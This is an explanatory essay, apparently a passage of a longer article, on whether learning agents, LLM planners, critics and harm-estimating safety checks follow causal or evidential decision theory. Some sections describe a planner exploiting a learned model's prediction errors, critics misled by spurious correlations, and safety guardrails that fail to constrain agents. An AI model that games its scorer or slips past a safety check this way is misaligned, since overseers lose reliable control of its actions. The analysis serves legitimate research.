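Oesterheld assumed an agent that follows either CDT or EDT, and left open which theory, if any, describes real learning algorithms. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues answered part of this question in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They studied value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each act, mostly take the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others.

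In some problems, the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as to its acts. For example, a self-driving car might find on any given day that careful driving works best. But once other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they cut these cars off more often, which makes careful driving slower and less safe.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor forecasts one box with the same probability. One box pays 10 if the forecast was one box and 0 otherwise, while two boxes pay 15 or 5. On average, then:

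- taking one box pays 10p
- taking both boxes pays 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole pays p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which pays 10. But at any fixed p, taking two boxes pays 5 more, so the learner does that more often. This lowers p and the average payoff of both choices. If the learner converges, it always takes two boxes and earns 5.

Bell and colleagues prove more generally that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, under which every act the agent takes is the best available given the environment's response to that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually takes only the acts it estimates to have the highest value, and that these estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Several standard algorithms meet these conditions if they keep exploring, learn at suitable rates and face environments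 that respond smoothly to the policy.

In Newcomb's problem this amounts to CDT, but the learner doesn't always settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death forecasts the agent's policy and goes to the city where it expects the agent to be. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability, which earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner, a common kind, takes the act that looks best except for a small and shrinking share of experiments, so it can never mix the two equally. It keeps switching cities, and since Death can nearly always forecast its current favourite, its average reward falls towards 0.

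Some learners that mix acts more smoothly reached the ratifiable policy in an uneven version of Death in Damascus when they reduced their exploration slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which such a learner almost surely never converges. They also simulated ε-greedy learners in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as large as a win and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities. These learners went through longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect that even the overall frequency of each act never converges in this game, but they have not proved it.

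### Forecasting the policy or the act

These results seem to conflict with *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018), which shows that an agent who repeats whatever preceded high rewards in similar problems will follow EDT. The two cases differ in what the predictor knows. If it forecasts each individual act with 90% accuracy, the agent wins much more on average after taking one box than after taking two. Any competent learner then takes one box, and Bell and colleagues agree that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. If the predictor knows only the probability p, nobody can foresee the coin toss that selects the act, so the act carries no evidence about the forecast. Bell and colleagues consider this version more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise its acts while its source code reveals the probabilities.

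Kosoy adds a case in which the predictor learns from the agent's past choices. Taking one box for long enough then causes the predictor to start filling the closed box, so a learner that gives enough weight to later rounds will take one box. It would take two if the predictor used only the learner's source code.

The distinction also affects overseers who judge by the act. Suppose an evidential overseer of Bell and colleagues' problem thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Seeing the agent take one box raises the overseer's average estimate of p to 0.82, for a score of 8.2. Seeing it take both lowers the estimate to 0.18, for a score of 6.8, so the scores favour taking one box. But if the overseer knows p exactly, they learn nothing more from the act, and the scores are 10p for one box and 10p + 5 for both. An evidential overseer who can read the agent's policy would therefore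 train it to take both boxes, just as a causal one would.

An agent can avoid the trap by evaluating whole policies instead of acts. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built does this with a ready-made model of the predictor. They report that it also does as well as possible in Death in Damascus, where it has to randomise.

### Training a language model against its twin

Language models usually learn by other algorithms, which don't keep a value for each act. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) tests one such algorithm on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. In each game the model could, in effect, give up one point to give its copy two. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1.

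The training sampled 16 answers to the same prompt, graded each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced answers that beat the group's average. If eight answers cooperate, each cooperator's grade is about −0.07 and each defector's is about 1.07, so training reinforces defection. The group's average grade equals the share of cooperators, so it falls from 1 to 0 as the model moves from always cooperating to always defecting.

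After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Kimi called cooperating with a twin irrational in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. The experiment shows that training can change a model's stated views, but not how much ordinary training does so, because it used games designed to produce the effect with little training.

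A commenter on the experiment explains why the same algorithm would favour two boxes in Newcomb's problem. All the answers in a group come from the same policy, so they share p and differ only in the act. For any given p, taking two boxes always pays more. Others point out that the result would change if training compared copies with slightly different weights, each facing its own twin. More cooperative copies could then earn more, and training would reinforce cooperation.

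A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes another exception, in which the twins share their random numbers and so always act alike. Cooperating then earns 1 and defecting earns 0, so training favours cooperation. The commenter also doubts that a model that defects in training must still defect when it is used later. A model that understood its situation could cooperate after training, reasoning that its actions are now evidence about its surroundings, although they were not during training.

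## Whether the overseer result holds for planners and logical agents

In reinforcement learning, a score changes how an agent behaves later. Many planners instead use scores immediately to choose a plan. One part of the program proposes plans, another scores them, and the program carries out the highest-scoring plan. These parts resemble an agent and an overseer, so the overseer result might show which part's decision theory governs the program's choices.

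The premises behind Oesterheld's proof suggest three questions to ask about any system:

- Does one part of the system score plans while another chooses among them? Both parts can run on the same language model, as long as the choice depends on the score.
- Does the chooser maximise the expected score?
- Does the scorer judge the plan alone, or does it wait for the results?

If a separate scorer exists and the chooser maximises its expected score, the answer to the last question determines which part's decision theory the system follows. If the scorer evaluates only the plan, the system follows the scorer's decision theory. If it scores only after seeing the results, the chooser has to predict the score, and the system follows the decision theory used for that prediction. This test, like the derivations and worked examples below, is inferred from Oesterheld's premises and is not a published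 theorem. The designs and measurements come from the papers on particular systems.

### Scoring plans before carrying them out

The simplest case is a planner that scores every plan before it acts. Let π be a plan, s(π) its score, U the utility of the outcome, and R the score of the plan the planner chooses.

1. E[R | π] = E[R | do(π)] = s(π), because the score depends only on the plan.
2. s(π) = E[U | π] if the scorer conditions on the plan, and s(π) = E[U | do(π)] if it intervenes.

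The planner therefore follows EDT if its scorer conditions and CDT if its scorer intervenes. With the earlier scores for Newcomb's problem, it takes one box in the first case and both boxes in the second.

This case is easier than Oesterheld's because the planner reads the scores instead of predicting them, so the proof doesn't need the law of total expectation. The chooser's attitude to risk also makes no difference. Since each plan has just one score, a chooser that considers only the worst possible score picks the same plan as one that averages.

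*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a planner of this type. One call to a language model proposes several acts. A second call simulates each act to predict the immediate reward and the next observation, and a third estimates the value of continuing from there. The planner adds the reward to the discounted future value, subtracts a penalty for each step, and executes the act with the highest total.

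The simulating model receives the act as input, along with the current observation and the history, and the formula has no do-operator, so in form this is conditioning. But a language model told to simulate "the agent takes one box" could say the closed box is full because the predictor is usually right, or leave its contents unspecified because the choice comes too late to affect them. The formula doesn't determine which it will do, so someone would have to test the model to find out which theory the planner follows.

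The planner in Madapathi's *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) explicitly treats its acts as interventions. It simulates each candidate act three steps ahead, discards those it predicts will be unsafe, and takes the remaining act with the best predicted result. If none remains, it defers. In the main design, an act sets a variable to a value and stops that variable's usual causes from affecting it. For other prediction models, Madapathi adds a "do-wrapper", which predicts the next state as if nobody had acted, overwrites the variables that the act sets, and continues the simulation from there.

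The wrapper made the planners safer. On a scale where 0 is the violation rate of a planner with the true model and 1 is that of a planner that expects its acts to change nothing, one model's score fell from 0.49 to 0.38 and another's from 0.45 to 0.36. The wrapper helped because the models had learned the effects of the acts inaccurately. The improvement isn't evidence for CDT over EDT. The acts in the training data were random, so they carried no information about hidden facts, and conditioning and intervening had the same correct answer.

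### Errors in the scores

If a scorer determines a planner's choices, the scorer's mistakes affect those choices too. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *CriticJEPA*, using a simulated robot in a maze. A learned model predicted where each sequence of movements would lead, and the planner preferred sequences that ended close to the goal. The model takes the movements as an ordinary input, much as a Markov decision process does.

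One planner adjusted its movements step by step to improve the predicted result. During the first 10 adjustments, the real distance from the goal, measured in the model's own representation, fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling, because the planner had found movements whose results the model predicted wrongly. Liu and colleagues' method generates 100 plausible sequences and picks the one with the best score, without adjusting any of them. It reduced the real distance to 20.2.

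They also tested how well the model could rank eight plans from the same starting point. It identified the best plan 12% of the time among plans from long searches, no better than chance, and 22% of the time among the plausible sequences. The model was the same in both tests, so how accurately a scorer ranks plans depends on which plans it is given.

Errors like these could matter more for a scorer that intervenes than for one that conditions. In Newcomb's problem, the causal scores are about 500,000 and differ by only 1,000, so an error of 0.2% could reverse them, and the planner might take one box by mistake. The evidential scores differ by 799,000, so an equally inaccurate evidential scorer would almost never lead a planner to take both boxes.

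### Critics that predict later results

A common way to improve a language model's work is to sample many answers and keep the one that a critic scores highest. If the critic judges each answer on its merits, this is the same as scoring plans before acting, and the decision theory the system follows depends on how the critic supposes the act. However, the system can choose only among the answers it samples. Suppose a model takes one box in 30% of its answers and the critic scores those answers highest. With eight samples, the system takes one box 94% of the time, because in the other 6% no sample does.

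Many critics instead predict a verdict that comes later, such as whether a program will pass its tests. When the verdict reports the result itself, R = U, so

E[R | π] = E[U | π] and E[R | do(π)] = E[U | do(π)].

The critic now makes the predictions for the chooser, and the system's decision theory depends on how the critic supposes the act. This holds whether the person who gives the final verdict believes in EDT or CDT.

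Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic like this for coding agents. It estimates the chance of success from the record of an agent's work. They trained it on about 150,000 pieces of real work. For 4% of them, the researchers knew how much of the agent's code had survived into the final version. For the rest, the critic learned to recognise 24 features of the record, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user.

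Wang and colleagues tested the critic on programming tasks where some of eight attempts passed the tests and others failed. The highest-scoring attempt passed 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random attempt. They also used the critic to stop early, accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5. This raised the pass rate by 17.7 points over random choice and needed 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight. A maximiser or a satisficer can thus use the same critic, but only the maximiser meets the conditions of the overseer result.

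This critic conditions on the record of the work, which can mislead it just as the smoking gene misleads a planner. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and the length of an attempt has no effect on whether it succeeds. Attempts at easy tasks succeed 90% of the time and are short 80% of the time. Attempts at hard tasks succeed 30% of the time and are short 20% of the time.

- Conditioning: a short attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and a long one with probability 0.42.
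- Intervening: both succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

A critic given only the length would always rate the short attempt higher. But all eight attempts are at the same task, so difficulty doesn't vary between them and favoring the short ones doesn't help. It would do harm if short attempts were slightly worse on any given task. A critic that is also given the task can avoid this mistake to the extent that it can judge how hard the task is.

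One of Wang and colleagues' results may reflect this kind of problem. When they pooled attempts at different tasks, a critic trained only on benchmark tasks could tell successes from failures slightly better than chance. But when the critic chose among eight attempts at one task, its choice passed only 45.6% of the time, worse than choosing at random. Other explanations are possible, since the paper doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

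Selecting among answers can also break a correlation that the critic learned. Suppose a predictor forecasts the first of the eight answers with 90% accuracy, and fills the closed box if it predicts that this answer will take one box. In records of single answers, those that take one box find the million 90% of the time. A critic trained on those records will pick a one-box answer whenever there is one, even if it isn't the first. If the model takes one box in 30% of its answers, the system finds the million in only about 35% of the cases where it takes one box. The critic still determines the choice, but its estimates are no longer accurate for the system as a whole.

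Whether a system can maximise expected score also depends on the form of its critic's answers. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a verifier that reads a coding agent's record and predicts whether the code will pass its tests. In the verifier's reinforcement learning stage, a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If the chance of passing is p, answering "yes" earns 2p − 1 on average and "no" earns 1 − 2p. The best policy is therefore to answer "yes" whenever p is above one half, ignoring a training term that keeps the verifier close to its earlier behaviour. Attempts with a 60% and a 95% chance of passing then get the same answer. A system that used only these answers could not tell which attempt was better, whereas one that used the underlying probabilities could still maximise the expected score.

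### Checks that estimate harm

Some systems score a proposed act only for the harm it might do. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built such a check for agents that operate a computer. In one of their examples, an agent proposes changing the computer's main version of the programming language Python. This would get a project running but break other software that depends on the old version.

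Before each act, a language model predicts the immediate effect and the longer-term risks, and lists the safety rules that the act would violate. A fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. The agent may take any act whose score is at or below a threshold. If no act qualifies, the agent gets an explanation and tries again. The model takes the proposed act as an ordinary input, without a do-operator.

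The way the check supposes that an act is performed determines whether the agent may take it. The agent then uses its own rule, whatever that is, to choose among the permitted acts. A guarded agent can therefore follow one decision theory about harm and another about everything else.

Yoshua Bengio's group has proposed a check that does intervene. In *Scientist AI*, their design for an AI that predicts without pursuing goals, the predictor also guards its own answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the probability of a harmful event H after releasing an answer with its probability after withholding it:

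increase = logit P(H | do(release)) − logit P(H | do(withhold)),

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). The system withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α, and treats a negative increase as zero. Bengio and colleagues require that supposing a release changes the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past, as in CDT.

In the smoking gene example, with the earlier figures, the chance of cancer is 0.6 for smokers and 0.1 for abstainers. A check that conditioned on the act would compute an increase of about 2.6 and forbid smoking at any threshold up to that. A check that intervenes on the act computes a chance of 0.3 whether or not the person smokes, so the increase is zero and the check permits smoking at any positive threshold.

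Earlier work on this idea used ordinary conditional probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives bounds on the probability of harm conditional on past data and the current input. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that such a probability is undefined when the proposed scenario has probability zero, and suggests rejecting any query whose premise is too improbable. EDT has the same difficulty with acts the agent is certain not to take. An intervention avoids the difficulty because it doesn't require the act to have a positive probability.

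Bengio and colleagues mention two limits that also matter for the overseer result. Their comparison assumes that withholding an answer is cautious, which may be false if someone urgently needs the answer. And a series of individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk. If each of 100 answers increased the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the increases added up, the odds would rise about 148-fold, although every answer would stay below a threshold of 0.1. Oesterheld's proof covers one decision, so checking single acts doesn't establish which policy the system follows over time.

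Predictions may also influence an agent less than its design suggests. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could consult them, and agents that could act only if the predicted consequences were acceptable. On office-style computer tasks, the agents that could consult predictions did so 25% to 47% of the time. They usually changed their action afterwards, but the change made the action safer in at most 20% of cases by the paper's measure.

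Making the check compulsory raised the safety score on these tasks for all four models tested. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 72.5 to 78.3, while its task completion fell from 89.8 to 85.2. On household tasks the results were mixed. Zhao and colleagues also found that safety gains sometimes persisted when they deliberately corrupted the predictions. In those cases the agent can't have been maximising a score based on what the predictions said. Perhaps any warning makes an agent more careful. Whatever the explanation, finding a scorer in a system's design isn't enough to show that it determines the system's choices.

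### Tests that only pass or reject a plan

A goal test scores a plan 1 or 0. If the planner looked for the plan most likely to pass, the overseer result would apply, and the utility function would be the two-valued kind that Haddawy and Hanks describe. But many planners take the first plan that passes. The scorer's decision theory then determines which plans pass, and the planner carries out whichever of them its search reaches first.

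When a planner satisfices, how much the scorer controls its choice depends on the threshold for passing a plan. If the threshold in Newcomb's problem is an expected payoff of $100,000, one-boxing and two-boxing both pass, whether the scorer conditions or intervenes, so the planner takes whichever it finds first. If the threshold is $500,500, a scorer that conditions passes only one-boxing ($900,000) and a scorer that intervenes passes only two-boxing ($501,000), so the scorer fully determines the choice.

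Language models can also serve as goal tests. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) has a model check its own plan against a PDDL planning file. For each step, the model looks up the preconditions, verifies them and works out the next state. It then concludes that the plan is correct, that it is wrong, or that it doesn't reach the goal. The model takes the effects of each act from the file, so the file's author still decides how the planner supposes an act.

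*LLM-Cave* (2025) gives a critic more power, letting it review each act the planner proposes and override it before the system carries it out. The planner and critic used the same language model. A threshold, set at 0.7 in the experiments, controls how often the critic overrides the planner. A low threshold leaves most choices to the planner, and raising it shifts more of them to the critic, so neither part's decision rule determines every choice.

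### Models that ask for a high score

A sequence model that conditions on a high score doesn't maximise the expected score, so the overseer result doesn't cover it. But if the overseer judges only the act, every record of the same act has the same score, so a high score in the records can't be due to luck.

If the records contain an evidential overseer's scores for Newcomb's problem, 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, a model asked for a score of 900,000 always takes one box. If they contain a causal overseer's scores, a model asked for 501,000 always takes both. In each case the model does what the overseer's theory recommends, as it would if it maximised. This works only if the user knows the highest score and asks for exactly that. If the user asks for "at least 100,000", both choices qualify under either overseer's scores, and the model takes one box as often as the people in the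 records did.

### Agents that prove their score

A proof-based agent considers a possible act by deducing what it implies. This method isn't one of the two in Oesterheld's table. The proof of the overseer result doesn't apply to such an agent either, because the proof averages over probabilities, which logical implication doesn't provide.

Part of the conclusion holds if the overseer judges the act alone. The overseer's scoring rule is then a function from acts to numbers, which the agent can use to prove the score of each act. If the agent picks the act with the highest score, it follows the overseer's theory, so in the delivery problem it takes route B. If the overseer waits for the result before scoring, the agent again chooses route A, because that is the only route whose score it can prove.

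The spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem can mislead a badly designed agent even when its scoring rule is simple. The result therefore needs the further premise here that the agent finds the true score of every act and acts on those scores.

Oesterheld's result is a better fit for agents that intervene on the output of their own algorithm. Their causal graph has the required node for the shared algorithm, and they still assign probabilities to outcomes, so the law of total expectation applies.

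### A chooser that looks at the worst score

Oesterheld remarks that the law of total expectation applies only if the agent and the overseer both compute some form of expected utility. To see what can go wrong otherwise, suppose an overseer looks at some evidence about an option x before scoring it. With probability 1/2, the evidence leaves utilities of 0 and 10 equally likely, so the overseer gives a score of 5. Otherwise, the evidence shows that the utility is 4, and the overseer gives a score of 4.

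The agent chooses the option whose worst possible score is best. The worst score for x is 4, so the agent ranks a sure 4.2 above x and x above a sure 3. An expected-utility maximiser would rank x above both, because x's average utility is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5. An agent applying maximin to the outcomes would rank x below both, because x's utility could be 0. So the agent and overseer together follow neither the overseer's rule nor the agent's.

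The ranking depends on how much the overseer will learn, even when the possible outcomes of x and their probabilities stay the same. The agents therefore do not simply follow expected utility with some aversion to risk.

| What the overseer learns about x | Possible scores | Worst score | Place of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 4.5 | above a sure 4.2 |
| Only whether the utility is 4 | 5 or 4 | 4 | between a sure 4.2 and a sure 3 |
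| The exact utility | 0, 4 or 10 | 0 | below a sure 3 |

No utility function over the outcomes can produce all three rankings. The overseer and agent together follow the overseer's rule in the first row, where the overseer judges only the option, and the agent's rule in the last row, where the overseer sees the full result. These two extremes match the pattern of Oesterheld's result, but between them the overseer and agent follow a rule that nobody chose.

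Swapping the roles also produces a mixture. If the overseer scores x by its worst remaining outcome and the agent averages the scores, x is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. The pair then ranks x above a sure 1, unlike maximin over the outcomes, and below a sure 3, unlike expected utility.

### Priorities that a designer sets

In many BDI agents, the designer decides which plan the agent prefers when several are usable, for instance by putting it first in the program file. These priorities work like scores that an overseer assigned in advance, and the agent picks the usable plan with the highest priority. Because the priority depends on the plan and its conditions, not on the outcome, the designer's rule determines which decision theory the agent follows under the test.

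If the designer ranked the plans by expected utility, the agent's choices will reflect the designer's way of supposing each act. An agent whose designer put "take one box" first because one-boxers usually end up richer behaves as EDT recommends, even though its program contains no probabilities. Oesterheld mentions that an overseer could also reward acts "deontologically", for being of a certain kind, whatever their consequences. A designer who always puts "ask permission" first does this. The priorities then don't estimate utility, so the agent follows the designer's rule rather than EDT or CDT.

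Fixed priorities also violate Oesterheld's premise that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Suppose the designer put route B first because it delivers the parcel 95% of the time, and the agent then learns that a flood has cut that rate to 50%. Route B is now worth 8, while route A is still worth 10. The agent still takes B unless the designer thought of floods and wrote them into the plan's conditions.
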